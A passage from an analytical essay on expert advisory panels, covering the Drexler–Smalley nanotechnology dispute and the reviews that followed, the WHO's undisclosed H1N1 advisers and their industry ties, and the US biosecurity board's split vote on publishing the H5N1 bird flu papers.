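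Researchers could study the first danger in animals, and a few had begun to. *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's review of the American nanotechnology programme, described two 2004 studies in which researchers put carbon nanotubes into the windpipes of mice or rats. Both teams found toxic effects unlike those of familiar fine particles such as carbon black. David Warheit, who led one team, worked for the chemical company DuPont, which also supplied his nanotubes. Publications on the toxicity of familiar ultrafine particles outnumbered those on engineered ones by about 100 to one.

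The second warning came from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler imagined "molecular assemblers", devices that would hold molecules in the right positions to react. They could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Drexler expected them to bring clean manufacturing and something close to immortality, but also wrote that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines pose basic threats" to life on Earth (Baum 2003, *Nanotechnology*). An essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000 and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* in 2002 brought the idea to a much larger audience.

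### Drexler against Smalley

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a machine controlling a chemical reaction would need a "finger" for every atom involved. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space together. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

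On 1 December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* published four letters between the two men, with an introduction by Baum. Drexler began by calling the fingers argument a straw man. He wrote that he had never proposed picking up single atoms. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together, as enzymes and ribosomes do in cells, and the atoms inside each molecule would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours.

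Smalley apologised for any misrepresentation and then posed a dilemma. If the assembler used something like an enzyme, it would need water, so it could not make silicon, steel or most other materials that modern technology depends on. If it worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He asked Drexler to explain this chemistry.

Drexler replied that his design contained no enzymes. He described a miniature factory, with computers, conveyors and positioning arms, in which machinery replaced the random motion of molecules in a liquid. Holding two molecules in the best alignment would let them collide repeatedly until they reacted, and keeping other molecules away would prevent most unwanted reactions. He calculated that, for "suitably chosen reactants", such a machine could carry out millions of steps a second about as reliably as a computer flips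 its switches.

In the last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. The atoms in two reacting molecules have to move together along a particular path, and an arm that can push and turn in only a few directions cannot steer them all. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably was probably "very, very short".

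By this point the disagreement was fairly narrow. Drexler and Smalley both rejected atom-sized fingers, and both expected some reactions to work. They disagreed about how many reactions a machine could control by position alone, and whether there were enough to build a useful factory or a copy of the machine. Experiments could answer that, but neither man had many to offer. When Drexler wrote of "suitably chosen reactants", he assumed that enough of them existed. Smalley ended by treating Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work, but the lack of a strategy so far did not show that it was impossible. Nobody had built Drexler's machinery, but The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine sympathetic to him, wrote that nobody had managed to sustain a scientific case against him.

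The exchange also changed what a panel would have to assess. Drexler now said that his proposed factories could build more factories but would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". He still warned of deliberate abuse, so a panel could refute grey goo without addressing his main concern.

Both men had a stake in the debate. Smalley had campaigned for a national nanotechnology programme and believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for it. Drexler chaired the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded to prepare society for such technologies, and he wanted a coordinated engineering effort to build the machines he proposed. These commitments were mostly intellectual, although federal research money depended on who won the argument. Drexler twice called for an independent scientific review, but Smalley didn't respond to the suggestion in either of his letters.

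### The British working group

In June 2003 the British science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and the Royal Academy of Engineering for an independent study of nanotechnology. In the foreword to HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering Report* (2005), he said he wanted a basis for regulation that would address public concerns and still let the technology develop. Corporate Watch (2004), a group that campaigns against corporate power, claimed that he had already decided there was no problem and wanted eminent scientists to "park" the controversy.

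The academies, not the minister, chose the working group. Ann Dowling, a Cambridge engineer, chaired it. Its members included Deirdre Hutton of the National Consumer Council, the philosopher Onora O'Neill and the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt, along with physicists, engineers and Anthony Seaton, a specialist in lung disease. Some of the scientists worked on nanotechnology themselves, including Mark Welland, who grew nanowires at Cambridge. The academies thus relied mainly on a balanced membership, whereas the Asilomar organisers had mostly invited scientists who used recombinant DNA and kept the agenda narrow.

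The group invited written evidence, held meetings with scientists, companies and campaigners, and commissioned research on public attitudes. It finished in 13 months, near the upper limit for a rapid panel. The Royal Society published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* on 29 July 2004 as a consensus report, with no minority statement or recorded vote.

The group's main recommendation on nanoparticles was that, until more was known, factories and laboratories should treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as if they were hazardous, and everyone should avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible. The group also wanted the government to set up an interdisciplinary research programme on their toxicity, but it did not ask for a general moratorium.

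People with quite different interests could accept this advice. One member of the group, writing in Physics World, called the report "a welcome dose of common sense". Corporate Watch was also pleased, and said the minister's plan had backfired because the report vindicated those who had raised concerns. The absence of dissent is less surprising given that the group's recommendations let scientists continue their research, perhaps with more money, and gave campaigners official recognition that the particles might be dangerous.

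According to the National Research Council, the government agreed in its first response that more research was necessary but included no plans for carrying it out. In December 2005 the government published a survey of what scientists knew about the risks of nanoparticles and what they still needed to learn.

The working group put self-replicating machines in a short annex. It said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or companies. That was probably enough to answer a regulator's questions about grey goo in 2004. It was a weaker answer to Drexler, whose first letter to Smalley had listed peer-reviewed articles on molecular manufacturing, including one from 1995 in the Royal Society's own *Philosophical Transactions*. Those articles did not show that anyone could build a self-replicating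 robot, so the annex was not necessarily wrong. But it assessed the frightening version of molecular manufacturing, a version Drexler had by then stopped defending.

### The American programme and its advisers

The United States set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate research across federal agencies, which together reported spending about $1.1 billion on that research in 2005. The law governing the programme, dated 3 December 2003, required outside reviews every three years.

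For regular advice, President George W. Bush named an existing body, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as the National Nanotechnology Advisory Panel in July 2004. The council advised on science and technology in general and had a strong business presence. Its members in those years included Michael Dell, the founder of the computer company; Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel; and the venture capitalist Floyd Kvamme, a co-chair. The National Research Council's reviewers welcomed the choice but recommended a separate, independent panel of people with practical experience in nanotechnology.

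The committee for this first review had 23 members. It began its workshops in February 2005 and published in 2006, so it was slower than a rapid panel but had a similar job. Going by the affiliations in the National Research Council's list, seven members worked for companies, including IBM, the military contractor L3 and the consultancy Deloitte, and two had retired from companies. Others came from universities, a national laboratory, the Union of Concerned Scientists and a church in Long Beach, California. Nobody on the list came from Drexler's institute or a similar group.

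Some committee members had ties to the programme they were reviewing. Thomas Theis of IBM was also an adviser to it. He belonged to a technical group that advised the president's council on nanotechnology, and sat on the advisory board of a network of laboratories that the programme had helped to create. The committee's vice chair, Cherry Murray, was a senior manager at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory of the energy department, which was one of the agencies under review. The National Science Foundation, another of those agencies, paid for the study. None of this shows that the conclusions were biased, and it would have been hard to find people with no connection to such a large programme. The published biographies mention the advisory posts and the jobs, but readers had to decide which ones were conflicts of interest.

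The committee was fairly critical on toxicity, concluding that nobody could yet rigorously assess the risk from engineered nanomaterials. It called for more research and advised some precautions in the meantime. The programme planned to spend $38.5 million, less than 4% of its budget, on environmental, health and safety research in 2006. The campaign group Environmental Defense wanted $100 million a year.

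Part of the difficulty was deciding which projects counted as safety research. The president's council defined it as work whose "primary purpose" was to understand and address risks, but the agencies that promoted nanotechnology classified their own projects. In December 2008 another National Research Council committee reviewed the programme's new strategy for safety research and concluded that it was not really a strategy, because it lacked a vision, clear goals and a plan for reaching them. The committee also thought the agencies had overstated their funding of safety research by counting many projects that had little to do with risk. The programme's officials defended their plan. The dispute was as much about an institutional conflict of interest as about science, since the same agencies were advancing the technology and judging whether they had studied its dangers enough.

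### What became of the self-replicating machines

Congress had given the 2006 committee two tasks that touched on Drexler's ideas. The committee was to determine whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing, and to assess the need for standards or guidelines on six subjects. The first two subjects were self-replicating nanoscale machines and the release of such machines into natural environments. The last was the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence.

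The literal question about self-assembly was easy to answer and had little to do with Drexler. In self-assembly, molecules drift and settle into stable arrangements on their own, as they do when water freezes. Manufacturers already used such processes to make membranes and simple sensors, so the committee answered yes. It added that simple self-assembly would fail for very complex objects because the process cannot correct mistakes. If one join in a million goes wrong, an object with 1,000 joins comes out perfect 99.9% of the time, but one with 10 million joins does so only about once in 22,000 attempts.

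The committee also chose to consider a broader question, whether anyone could build manufacturing systems that made complex products with molecular precision. It held a workshop where Drexler spoke twice and Smalley was not on the programme. Besides Drexler, at least five of the 18 speakers either belonged to organisations that promoted molecular manufacturing or, like the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, had modelled its machinery. Drexler and his supporters were witnesses rather than committee members, much like the ten experts in the last version of the invented case.

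The chapter that followed took Drexler's work seriously, and its notes cite him six times and never cite Smalley. It described an experiment in which researchers had used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction, so at least one reaction belonged on Smalley's list of workable reactions. It also noted that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment, which counts against Smalley's claim that enzymes work only in water. But the committee stressed the "vast gulf" between slow laboratory feats and mass production. It wrote that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that many of the key concepts had not been demonstrated experimentally. It compared them to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which can be read as a compliment or as a suggestion that the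 matter could wait.

The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or range of reactions of such systems "at this time". It advised the government to fund researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. This deferred the dispute, but the committee gave its reasons and described the kind of evidence that would help resolve it.

The committee did much less with the six subjects Congress had listed. In the preface, it wrote that it had considered the "more futuristic aspects of nanotechnology" and decided that assessing them would be "premature and speculative at best". It gave artificial intelligence as the example and referred to "similar topics popularized in science fiction", without naming self-replicating machines. It said it would address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks". In the chapter on responsible development, the committee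 drew conclusions about nanomaterials, ethics and public involvement, but recommended nothing on self-replicating machines, the first subject on Congress's list.

These two decisions are hard to reconcile. If nobody could predict what molecular manufacturing would eventually do, the committee had no firm basis for classing its dangers as merely perceived. It also treated missing data as a reason for precautions with nanoparticles, but as a reason to say nothing about the futuristic subjects. The committee could fairly have replied that nanoparticles existed, that workers were handling them and that laboratory animals had already fallen ill. Those facts justify putting nanoparticles first, but they don't explain why the committee couldn't write a page on which signs of progress should prompt someone to look at molecular machines again.

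The published text does not show whether the committee disagreed about the narrower scope. It contains no minority statement, but the committee reached its conclusions in closed sessions, and the reviewers' comments on the draft stayed confidential. At least one member, the biomaterials researcher Alan Goldstein, had a professional interest in far-reaching consequences. He had won an essay prize in 2003 for work on the ethics of "nature versus nanoengineering". He may have objected to dropping the futuristic subjects or agreed that they were premature. The reviewers included the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, who had publicly doubted that assemblers were workable, but there is no evidence that he influenced the choice of scope.

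The case shows that a panel can publish a unanimous report on a disputed risk without taking a position on it, but it doesn't prove that this committee narrowed its scope to avoid a quarrel. The chapter on feasibility suggests it didn't, because the committee chose to address the harder question there and could still agree on a text by saying how little anyone knew. The report also includes individual opinions. According to the National Research Council, an appendix contains summaries written and signed by speakers at the workshop on responsible development, and the preface recommends their observations on the consequences for society. These summaries resemble minority statements, but they came from witnesses rather than committee members, and no member had to say whether they were right.

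## The 2009 swine flu pandemic and the WHO's unnamed advisers

During the influenza pandemic of 2009–2010, the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, took advice from a panel whose members it refused to name until the emergency was over. The American nanotechnology reviewers had at least published their names and biographies. Most people who caught the new virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", recovered without treatment. By mid-2010 governments had large stocks of unused antiviral drugs and were trying to get out of their vaccine contracts. Journalists and politicians wanted to know who had advised the WHO and who else was paying those advisers.

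### A committee on the telephone

The panel was the first Emergency Committee to meet under the revised International Health Regulations, an agreement that binds nearly every country. The WHO's Director-General must hear the views of such a committee, and of the countries where the outbreak began, before declaring an international emergency. The committee only advises, so Margaret Chan, the Director-General in 2009, made the final decision.

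Chan also chose the members from a standing roster of experts, some nominated by countries and some by the Director-General, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the report of a committee that later reviewed the response. She looked for relevant expertise and a spread of regions. The roster held about 160 people, according to *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (2010), by the journalists Cohen and Carter. Chan picked 15 members and one adviser, who first met on 25 April 2009, within 48 hours of the WHO invoking the emergency rules. They met nine times, eight by teleconference and one by email.

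Their most consequential advice concerned the WHO's scale of pandemic phases, which tracked how widely a new flu virus was spreading rather than how ill it made people. Phase 6, a full pandemic, required sustained outbreaks in a second region of the world. Chan declared it on 11 June 2009 and, following the committee's advice, called the pandemic "moderate" in severity. The declaration activated contracts that some governments had signed in advance to buy vaccine, which manufacturers had invested about $4 billion in developing. The committee's judgement about how far the virus had spread could therefore start vaccine purchases, even though nobody had asked it whether companies should make the vaccine.

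The chair, the Australian professor John Mackenzie, usually called on members in alphabetical order, and they settled their advice by consensus, so there was no vote to publish. Members did disagree, however. Some later told the reviewers that Phase 6 had come too late, and none said it had come too early. For the critical move to Phase 5 on 29 April, Chan consulted only the chair, the vice-chair and the rapporteur, so the other members had no chance to object.

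A recorded vote would have shown more, as it did in an earlier decision about a flu drug. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 13 to 4 against approving zanamivir, an antiviral that governments later stockpiled, but the agency's managers approved it in 1999. Michael Elashoff, the agency's statistician on the case, told Cohen and Carter that the managers wanted something on the market in case of a pandemic. Because the count is available, outsiders can at least see that the managers overruled a clear majority.

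### Why the WHO withheld the names

The WHO usually names the members of an expert committee only after the committee finishes its work, often after a single day. But the Emergency Committee lasted more than 15 months. Its members signed a confidentiality agreement, declared their interests to the WHO and worked unpaid, according to WHO's *Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 briefing note 19* (2009). A spokesman told Cohen and Carter that the WHO wanted to protect the committee from outside influences. Mackenzie, who had advised the WHO during the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, remembered drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and governments putting pressure on advisers. He thought anonymity was "absolutely essential".

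Other advisers disagreed. The WHO's standing committee on vaccines did publish its members' names and summaries of their interests. Its chair, David Salisbury, said that journalists had wrongly blamed his group for the decisions on pandemic phases and abused its members personally, because they were the only advisers the journalists could identify. When the reviewers asked the Emergency Committee about anonymity, eight members and the adviser replied. Five of the nine wanted the WHO to disclose names and four, including Mackenzie, did not.

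Mackenzie's worry was reasonable, but the secrecy gave only weak protection against lobbying. Cohen and Carter identified three members of the committee by emailing about 15 flu experts from the roster and reading published biographies. A drug company with a large budget and many contacts in the field could probably have done the same. The secrecy also kept the public from checking the members' interests. Britain's government made a similar choice in 2020, when it at first kept the membership of its Covid-19 advisory group secret.

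### Who had ties, and who knew

The critics made three claims that need separate answers: that advisers had ties to drug companies, that the WHO hid those ties, and that the ties changed its advice.

The first claim is true. Cohen worked for the BMJ, a medical journal, and Carter for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London. Much of their article, published in June 2010, concerned an older document, the WHO's 2004 guidelines on vaccines and antivirals in a pandemic. It had three named authors of annexes:

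- Fred Hayden wrote the guidance on antivirals, which told countries considering these drugs that they would need to stockpile them in advance. He confirmed that Roche, which made the antiviral oseltamivir (Tamiflu), was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. GlaxoSmithKline, which made zanamivir, had paid him until 2002.
- Arnold Monto wrote about vaccines. He had received consultancy fees and research support from both companies.
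- Karl Nicholson wrote an overview of pandemic influenza. He had received fees and travel money from both companies, though he said that his financial relations with Roche ended in 2001.

Monto also sat on the 2009 Emergency Committee. The other two members whom Cohen and Carter identified, John Wood and Masato Tashiro, worked for public institutes and had no personal payments to report, although Wood's institute worked closely with vaccine makers.

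The WHO published the full list in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. According to WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*, five members and the adviser had declared relevant interests. Monto had consulted for five drug companies, for less than $10,000 each. The adviser, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, had consulted for three until 2007. Nancy Cox, Maria Zambon and Wood reported industry money for their laboratories or research units. Carter's organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted four more advisers with industry support than it had previously found (*WHO swine flu advisors declare links to drug companies*, 2010).

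The remaining member with an interest, Claude Thibeault, was a medical consultant to the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines. This role had no obvious connection to vaccines, but the committee also advised on travel, and from April 2009 Chan recommended that countries keep their borders open. There is no sign that Thibeault influenced this recommendation, and under the Regulations the WHO was already supposed to avoid unnecessary interference with travel. Critics concentrated on drug companies, but Thibeault's airline work gave him a fairly direct stake in one of the committee's main subjects.

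The WHO's published guidelines contained no statement of the authors' interests, although Monto and Nicholson had declared their industry ties in medical journals. The BMJ editorial *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* accepted that most of the experts made no secret of such ties in other settings. Hayden said that the experts had filled out declaration forms for the 2002 meeting where work on the guidelines began. When Cohen and Carter asked for the forms, the request went up to Chan's office, which refused it.

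The Emergency Committee's members disclosed their interests to the WHO, which shared them with the rest of the committee. The WHO decided that none of the interests justified excluding anyone, even from part of the discussion. The public learned of the interests only after the committee had dissolved. In both cases, advisers disclosed their interests to the organisers, but the people who had to rely on the advice could not see those disclosures where they would naturally look.

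### The Council of Europe's charge

The political attack came from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), where members of national parliaments debate human rights and other shared concerns. Its rapporteur, the British Labour MP Paul Flynn (2010), criticised the WHO, European Union agencies and national governments in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*. PACE (2010) endorsed his conclusions on 24 June, complaining of wasted public money, unjustified fear and "grave shortcomings" in transparency. It also found "overwhelming evidence" that the WHO had vastly overrated the pandemic's seriousness.

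The WHO had already replied to most of this. Keiji Fukuda, one of its senior officials, told a Council of Europe hearing in January 2010 that the drug industry had not improperly influenced its policies. Chan dismissed the allegations as "conspiracies". CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* reported that by June the WHO had repeatedly said it had appropriate procedures for managing conflicts of interest. Outsiders could not check this while the names and declarations were secret. When the WHO released them, Flynn welcomed the list and repeated his call for transparency.

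The WHO also made a mistake that was easy to read as a cover-up. On 4 May 2009 it removed a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from one of its web pages without announcing the change. The formal criteria for a pandemic had never strictly required severe illness, so the deletion probably made the page more accurate. But the WHO declared a pandemic five weeks later, and critics accused it of lowering the threshold for declaring one.

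Flynn's charge of exaggeration relied partly on hindsight. In an early Mexican study of 899 hospital patients, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August 2009 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which also advised on nanotechnology, described a possible scenario of 30,000–90,000 American deaths. That death toll proved to be about five times too high, but the WHO had not chosen the council's members.

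### The Fineberg review

Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the committee that reviewed the WHO's handling of the pandemic. The WHO had an institutional conflict of interest because it convened this review of its own conduct. Cohen and Carter pointed out that 13 of the original 29 reviewers came from the same roster as the Emergency Committee, and that one reviewer was Mackenzie, the Emergency Committee's chair. Mackenzie resigned from the review committee before it finished and then testified as a witness.

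The method was otherwise fairly open. The reviewers heard testimony in public, including from Flynn, BMJ editor Fiona Godlee and vaccine company executives. They had unrestricted access to the WHO's internal documents, though they signed non-disclosure agreements to see confidential legal papers. They deliberated in private but released draft conclusions for comment before finishing in spring 2011.

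They found "no evidence of attempted or actual influence by commercial interests" on the WHO's advice or decisions and said that, as far as they could tell, no critic had produced direct evidence of such influence. Medical Xpress (2010) had already noted that Cohen and Carter suggested but did not show that the ties had influenced the advice to buy drugs and vaccines.

The best evidence for the reviewers' conclusion is the timing, which doesn't depend on anyone's account of their own motives. The WHO waited to declare Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in communities in several regions. An adviser who wanted to activate vaccine contracts would have pressed for the declaration as early as possible. Mackenzie testified that several countries had made an "impassioned plea" in May not to move too soon.

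The interviews are weaker evidence. None of the committee members who replied had noticed pressure from third parties, but seven of the 15 did not reply. More importantly, a scientist whom a company has paid for years may come to think well of its products without ever feeling pressure. Internal documents would not reveal that either. The reviewers offered another explanation for the WHO's caution, that public health officials are trained to prevent disease and prefer to err on the side of safety. This is plausible, but commercial influence would have led to much the same advice, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

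The argument from timing also doesn't cover the 2004 guidelines. Roche was paying Hayden when he wrote an annex whose advice could increase the company's sales. He was also a main author of a Roche-sponsored study that claimed the drug cut hospital admissions by 60%. The Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, later could not verify that figure. Yet an author with no ties might have recommended stockpiles too. Officials feared a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, and a vaccine would have taken months to make. Whether the ties changed the 2004 advice remains unknown, and the WHO could have avoided the question by asking someone else to write the annex.

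The reviewers were harder on the WHO's procedures. They told the WHO that it lacked a sufficiently "robust, systematic and open" way of handling conflicts of interest, and that it should have named the Emergency Committee from the start. They recommended that it:

- publish members' names, backgrounds and relevant relationships when it proposed to appoint them;
- let the public comment while new members served a probationary period;
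- set clear standards for disqualifying people and for making exceptions;
- appoint an ethics officer;
- invite all members to every major deliberation.

The reviewers wanted the discussions to stay confidential so that members could speak freely. The probationary period is a sensible idea for any rapid panel. The National Academy of Sciences also has to invite public comment on its committees, but under the reviewers' plan, members could start work on the first day and leave later if someone discovered a serious conflict.

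### The rules now

The Director-General still chooses an emergency committee's members from the roster, considering expertise and geographical balance, and still makes the final decision. In practice the WHO has become more open, and it named the members of its Covid-19 emergency committee while they were serving.

In June 2024 the WHO's member states amended the *International Health Regulations (2005)*, adding, among other changes, a category called a "pandemic emergency". The amended text defines this as an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that has spread, or is at high risk of spreading, over a wide geographical area, and that meets other conditions. A high risk of spread can now meet that part of the definition, whereas in 2009 the WHO waited for proof of sustained outbreaks before declaring Phase 6. Advisers may therefore have to judge earlier and with less evidence,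 which leaves more room for their interests and convictions to influence their advice.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, but not everywhere. The United States is not bound by them because it formally rejected them, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. A few other governments also rejected them, mainly to keep control over their own health security.

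## Gain-of-function research: the US biosecurity board, 2011–2026

The United States already had a standing panel on dangerous biology in 2011, when two laboratories made forms of bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. The panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, advises the government on "dual-use" research, which has good purposes but could also be used to do harm. Unlike the WHO's flu advisers in 2009, its members served under their own names, and when they disagreed about the bird flu papers, they published a vote count and both sides' reasons. One member still accused the National Institutes of Health, which had funded both experiments and ran the board, of arranging a meeting so that the board would reverse its earlier advice.

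A committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed the board. In 2004 the committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, such as making a pathogen more virulent, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The health secretary, Mike Leavitt, chose the board's first 24 members. The US health department (HHS, 2005) announced that they would consider both national security and the needs of researchers.

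### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 virus rarely infected people and hardly ever spread between them, but it killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Flu researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each found that it probably could, at least among ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier's team started with the wild virus, while Kawaoka's used a less virulent one. The experiments were gain-of-function research of the most disputed kind because they made a dangerous pathogen more transmissible.

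In October 2011, the government asked the board whether *Nature* and *Science* should publish the two papers. The board advised them to publish the general results but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Twenty-two members explained this advice in *Science* in January 2012, in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The members called the situation "another Asilomar-type moment" and wrote that the board had agreed unanimously that the papers' experimental details "should be greatly limited".

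The board's acting chair, the microbiologist Paul Keim, later testified that the board had unanimously opposed publishing the papers as they stood, but had settled on redacted versions "by a split vote", according to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012). This is compatible with the earlier account if everyone wanted restrictions and some members wanted stricter or different ones. But readers of *Science* learned only about the unanimous part, much as readers of the Asilomar statement had not been told about its dissenters.

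The advice was not binding, but the government adopted it. Both journals agreed in principle, provided the government found a way to give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. On 20 January the two teams and other flu researchers voluntarily paused this type of work for 60 days.

### The meeting in Geneva

On 16 and 17 February 2012 the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss what to do with the papers and the viruses. CIDRAP News' *Flu News Scan* (2012) reported that the WHO published their names on the first day. It appears to have learned from criticism that it had not named the members of its swine flu committee.

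The names also showed who had a stake. Fouchier and Kawaoka took part and presented their own work. Editors from the two journals that planned to publish it also took part, as did Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute for infectious diseases. Butler, in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, described the participants as mainly flu researchers. Representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating were there too, and they had an obvious claim to attend because their people would be among the first to fall ill in an outbreak.

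The WHO itself had an interest in the outcome. After years of negotiation, its member states had agreed in 2011 on rules for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. In December the WHO had warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine this agreement. Countries might reasonably stop sending samples abroad if American officials decided who could read the results. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, thought that this concern and the heavy involvement of scientists would bias the group against restrictions. He told CIDRAP News (*WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, 2012) that how safe is safe enough is a question for society and not "for experts who have a horse in the race".

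After reading the full and redacted papers under tight security, the participants decided that redaction would not work. Nobody had a system for choosing who could see the removed details, sending them to many countries and keeping them secret. Knowledgeable scientists could probably also work out the details themselves, because the methods were not new. The group agreed to extend the pause in research and to delay publication while the WHO explained the work to the public.

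The group did not agree on the main question. Keiji Fukuda of the WHO told reporters that Keim and Fauci had not supported full publication. The WHO's written report lists "a preference, from a public health perspective, for full disclosure" among its consensus points, without naming either man or mentioning a disagreement. The word "preference" may have been a compromise everyone could accept. But an official who read only the report would not have known that the chair of the American board and the head of the institute that had funded the research had dissented.

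The agenda was also narrow, because the WHO had asked participants to look for practical solutions for these two papers and not to debate the wider social concerns. Fukuda said that later meetings would deal with the overall risks and benefits and include more kinds of people, but by then this first group had rejected the American board's compromise.

### Twelve votes to six

The health department reconvened the board in a closed session on 29 and 30 March. Both authors had revised their papers, and Fouchier answered questions for more than two hours. Members also heard a classified briefing from intelligence officials and new, unpublished information about how the virus was evolving in nature.

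The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Most reports give that margin, and the board's own record, NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), describes a "12-to-6 decision" in which six of "the 18 voting members" opposed publication. 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* gives the vote as 18 to six, probably because the reporter mistook the total number of voters for the number in favour.

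The majority wanted Fouchier to clarify parts of the paper first. They thought the paper would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and transmissible between ferrets through the air. They also expected the data to improve surveillance of flu in birds and people, and feared that withholding it would damage international cooperation.

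The minority thought the same experiments showed that the viruses in Fouchier's paper did spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the original strain, so the paper could help someone do harm almost immediately. They also doubted the benefits because wild viruses might evolve along other paths, watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones, and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

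The board reported this disagreement better than the panels at Asilomar, in nanotechnology or at the WHO had. Officials could see the margin and the reasons, and could see that the dispute was partly a factual one about how dangerous the altered virus was. The document doesn't name the six, but two became known within two weeks: Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, and Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge.

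### Osterholm's letter and the NIH's reply

On 12 April Osterholm sent a six-page letter to the other board members and to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, and somebody leaked it. He had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper and said he supported this kind of research in general. He objected to how the NIH had organised the meeting, but added that he was not suggesting a sinister motive. Patterson answered on 25 April. The table draws mainly on two CIDRAP News articles about the exchange, *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) and *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Osterholm's own research centre publishes CIDRAP News, but the articles set out both letters in detail.

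| Osterholm's charge | Patterson's reply |
|---|---|
| The agenda and speakers were one-sided and "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". | The NIH wanted only a rigorous discussion. Members received a draft agenda on 21 March, and she found no comments from him. |
| The speakers who discussed whether others could repeat the work did similar research themselves. | The board's own members were impartial experts and had discussed the point at length. |
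| Officials did not invite senior flu experts whom he had tried to include. | The NIH had received no suggestions from him. |
| Nobody from frontline surveillance of H5N1 spoke. | An official from the US agriculture department and one from the WHO represented that field. |
| The security briefing was incomplete and ignored careless or rogue scientists. | The briefers came from several agencies, and many members had found them "thorough and helpful". |
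| Dropping redaction only "kicked the can down the road" to the next paper. | He was confusing a specific task, advice on two papers, with a larger policy question that the government was already working on. |

Asked at a Senate committee hearing on 26 April about the alleged bias among the speakers the board had heard, Keim said, "I think that is true." The main speakers were Fouchier and Kawaoka, who wanted their papers published in prestigious journals, and a third scientist who collaborated with both teams. Keim didn't think the bias had mattered much, because board members were used to criticising other scientists' data and had asked tough questions.

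He may be right, but his reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The board resembled the panel of outside judges in the invented case of the ten experts. As Keim pointed out, its members came from outside both the small field of flu research and the agencies that paid for it. But outside judges depend on hearing witnesses from both sides, and most of the scientists invited here wanted the same result. A sceptical member could question Fouchier's data but could not easily supply the results a rival specialist might have brought.

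The dispute about uninvited experts rests on Osterholm's word against Patterson's. Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, reported Osterholm's claim that he had recommended several people. Patterson wrote that she and her staff had searched their email for his comments on the agenda. That search would not have found a suggestion he made by telephone. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the correspondence. The charge about surveillance depends partly on how expertise is defined, since a senior WHO official knows the subject without personally collecting samples from birds. The board also heard the argument itself, because the minority used it.

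Keim confirmed that officials at the security briefing told members that publication carried little risk of misuse and that refusing to publish would have serious political consequences. The evidence behind this was classified at a higher level than the briefing, so members "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". He thought the assessment had greatly affected their decisions. At the same hearing, Fauci disagreed with Osterholm and said that he trusted the director of national intelligence to tell the board what it needed to know. We can't judge the quality of the briefing from public sources, but the board's scientific expertise was of little use in assessing what may have been the decisive evidence.

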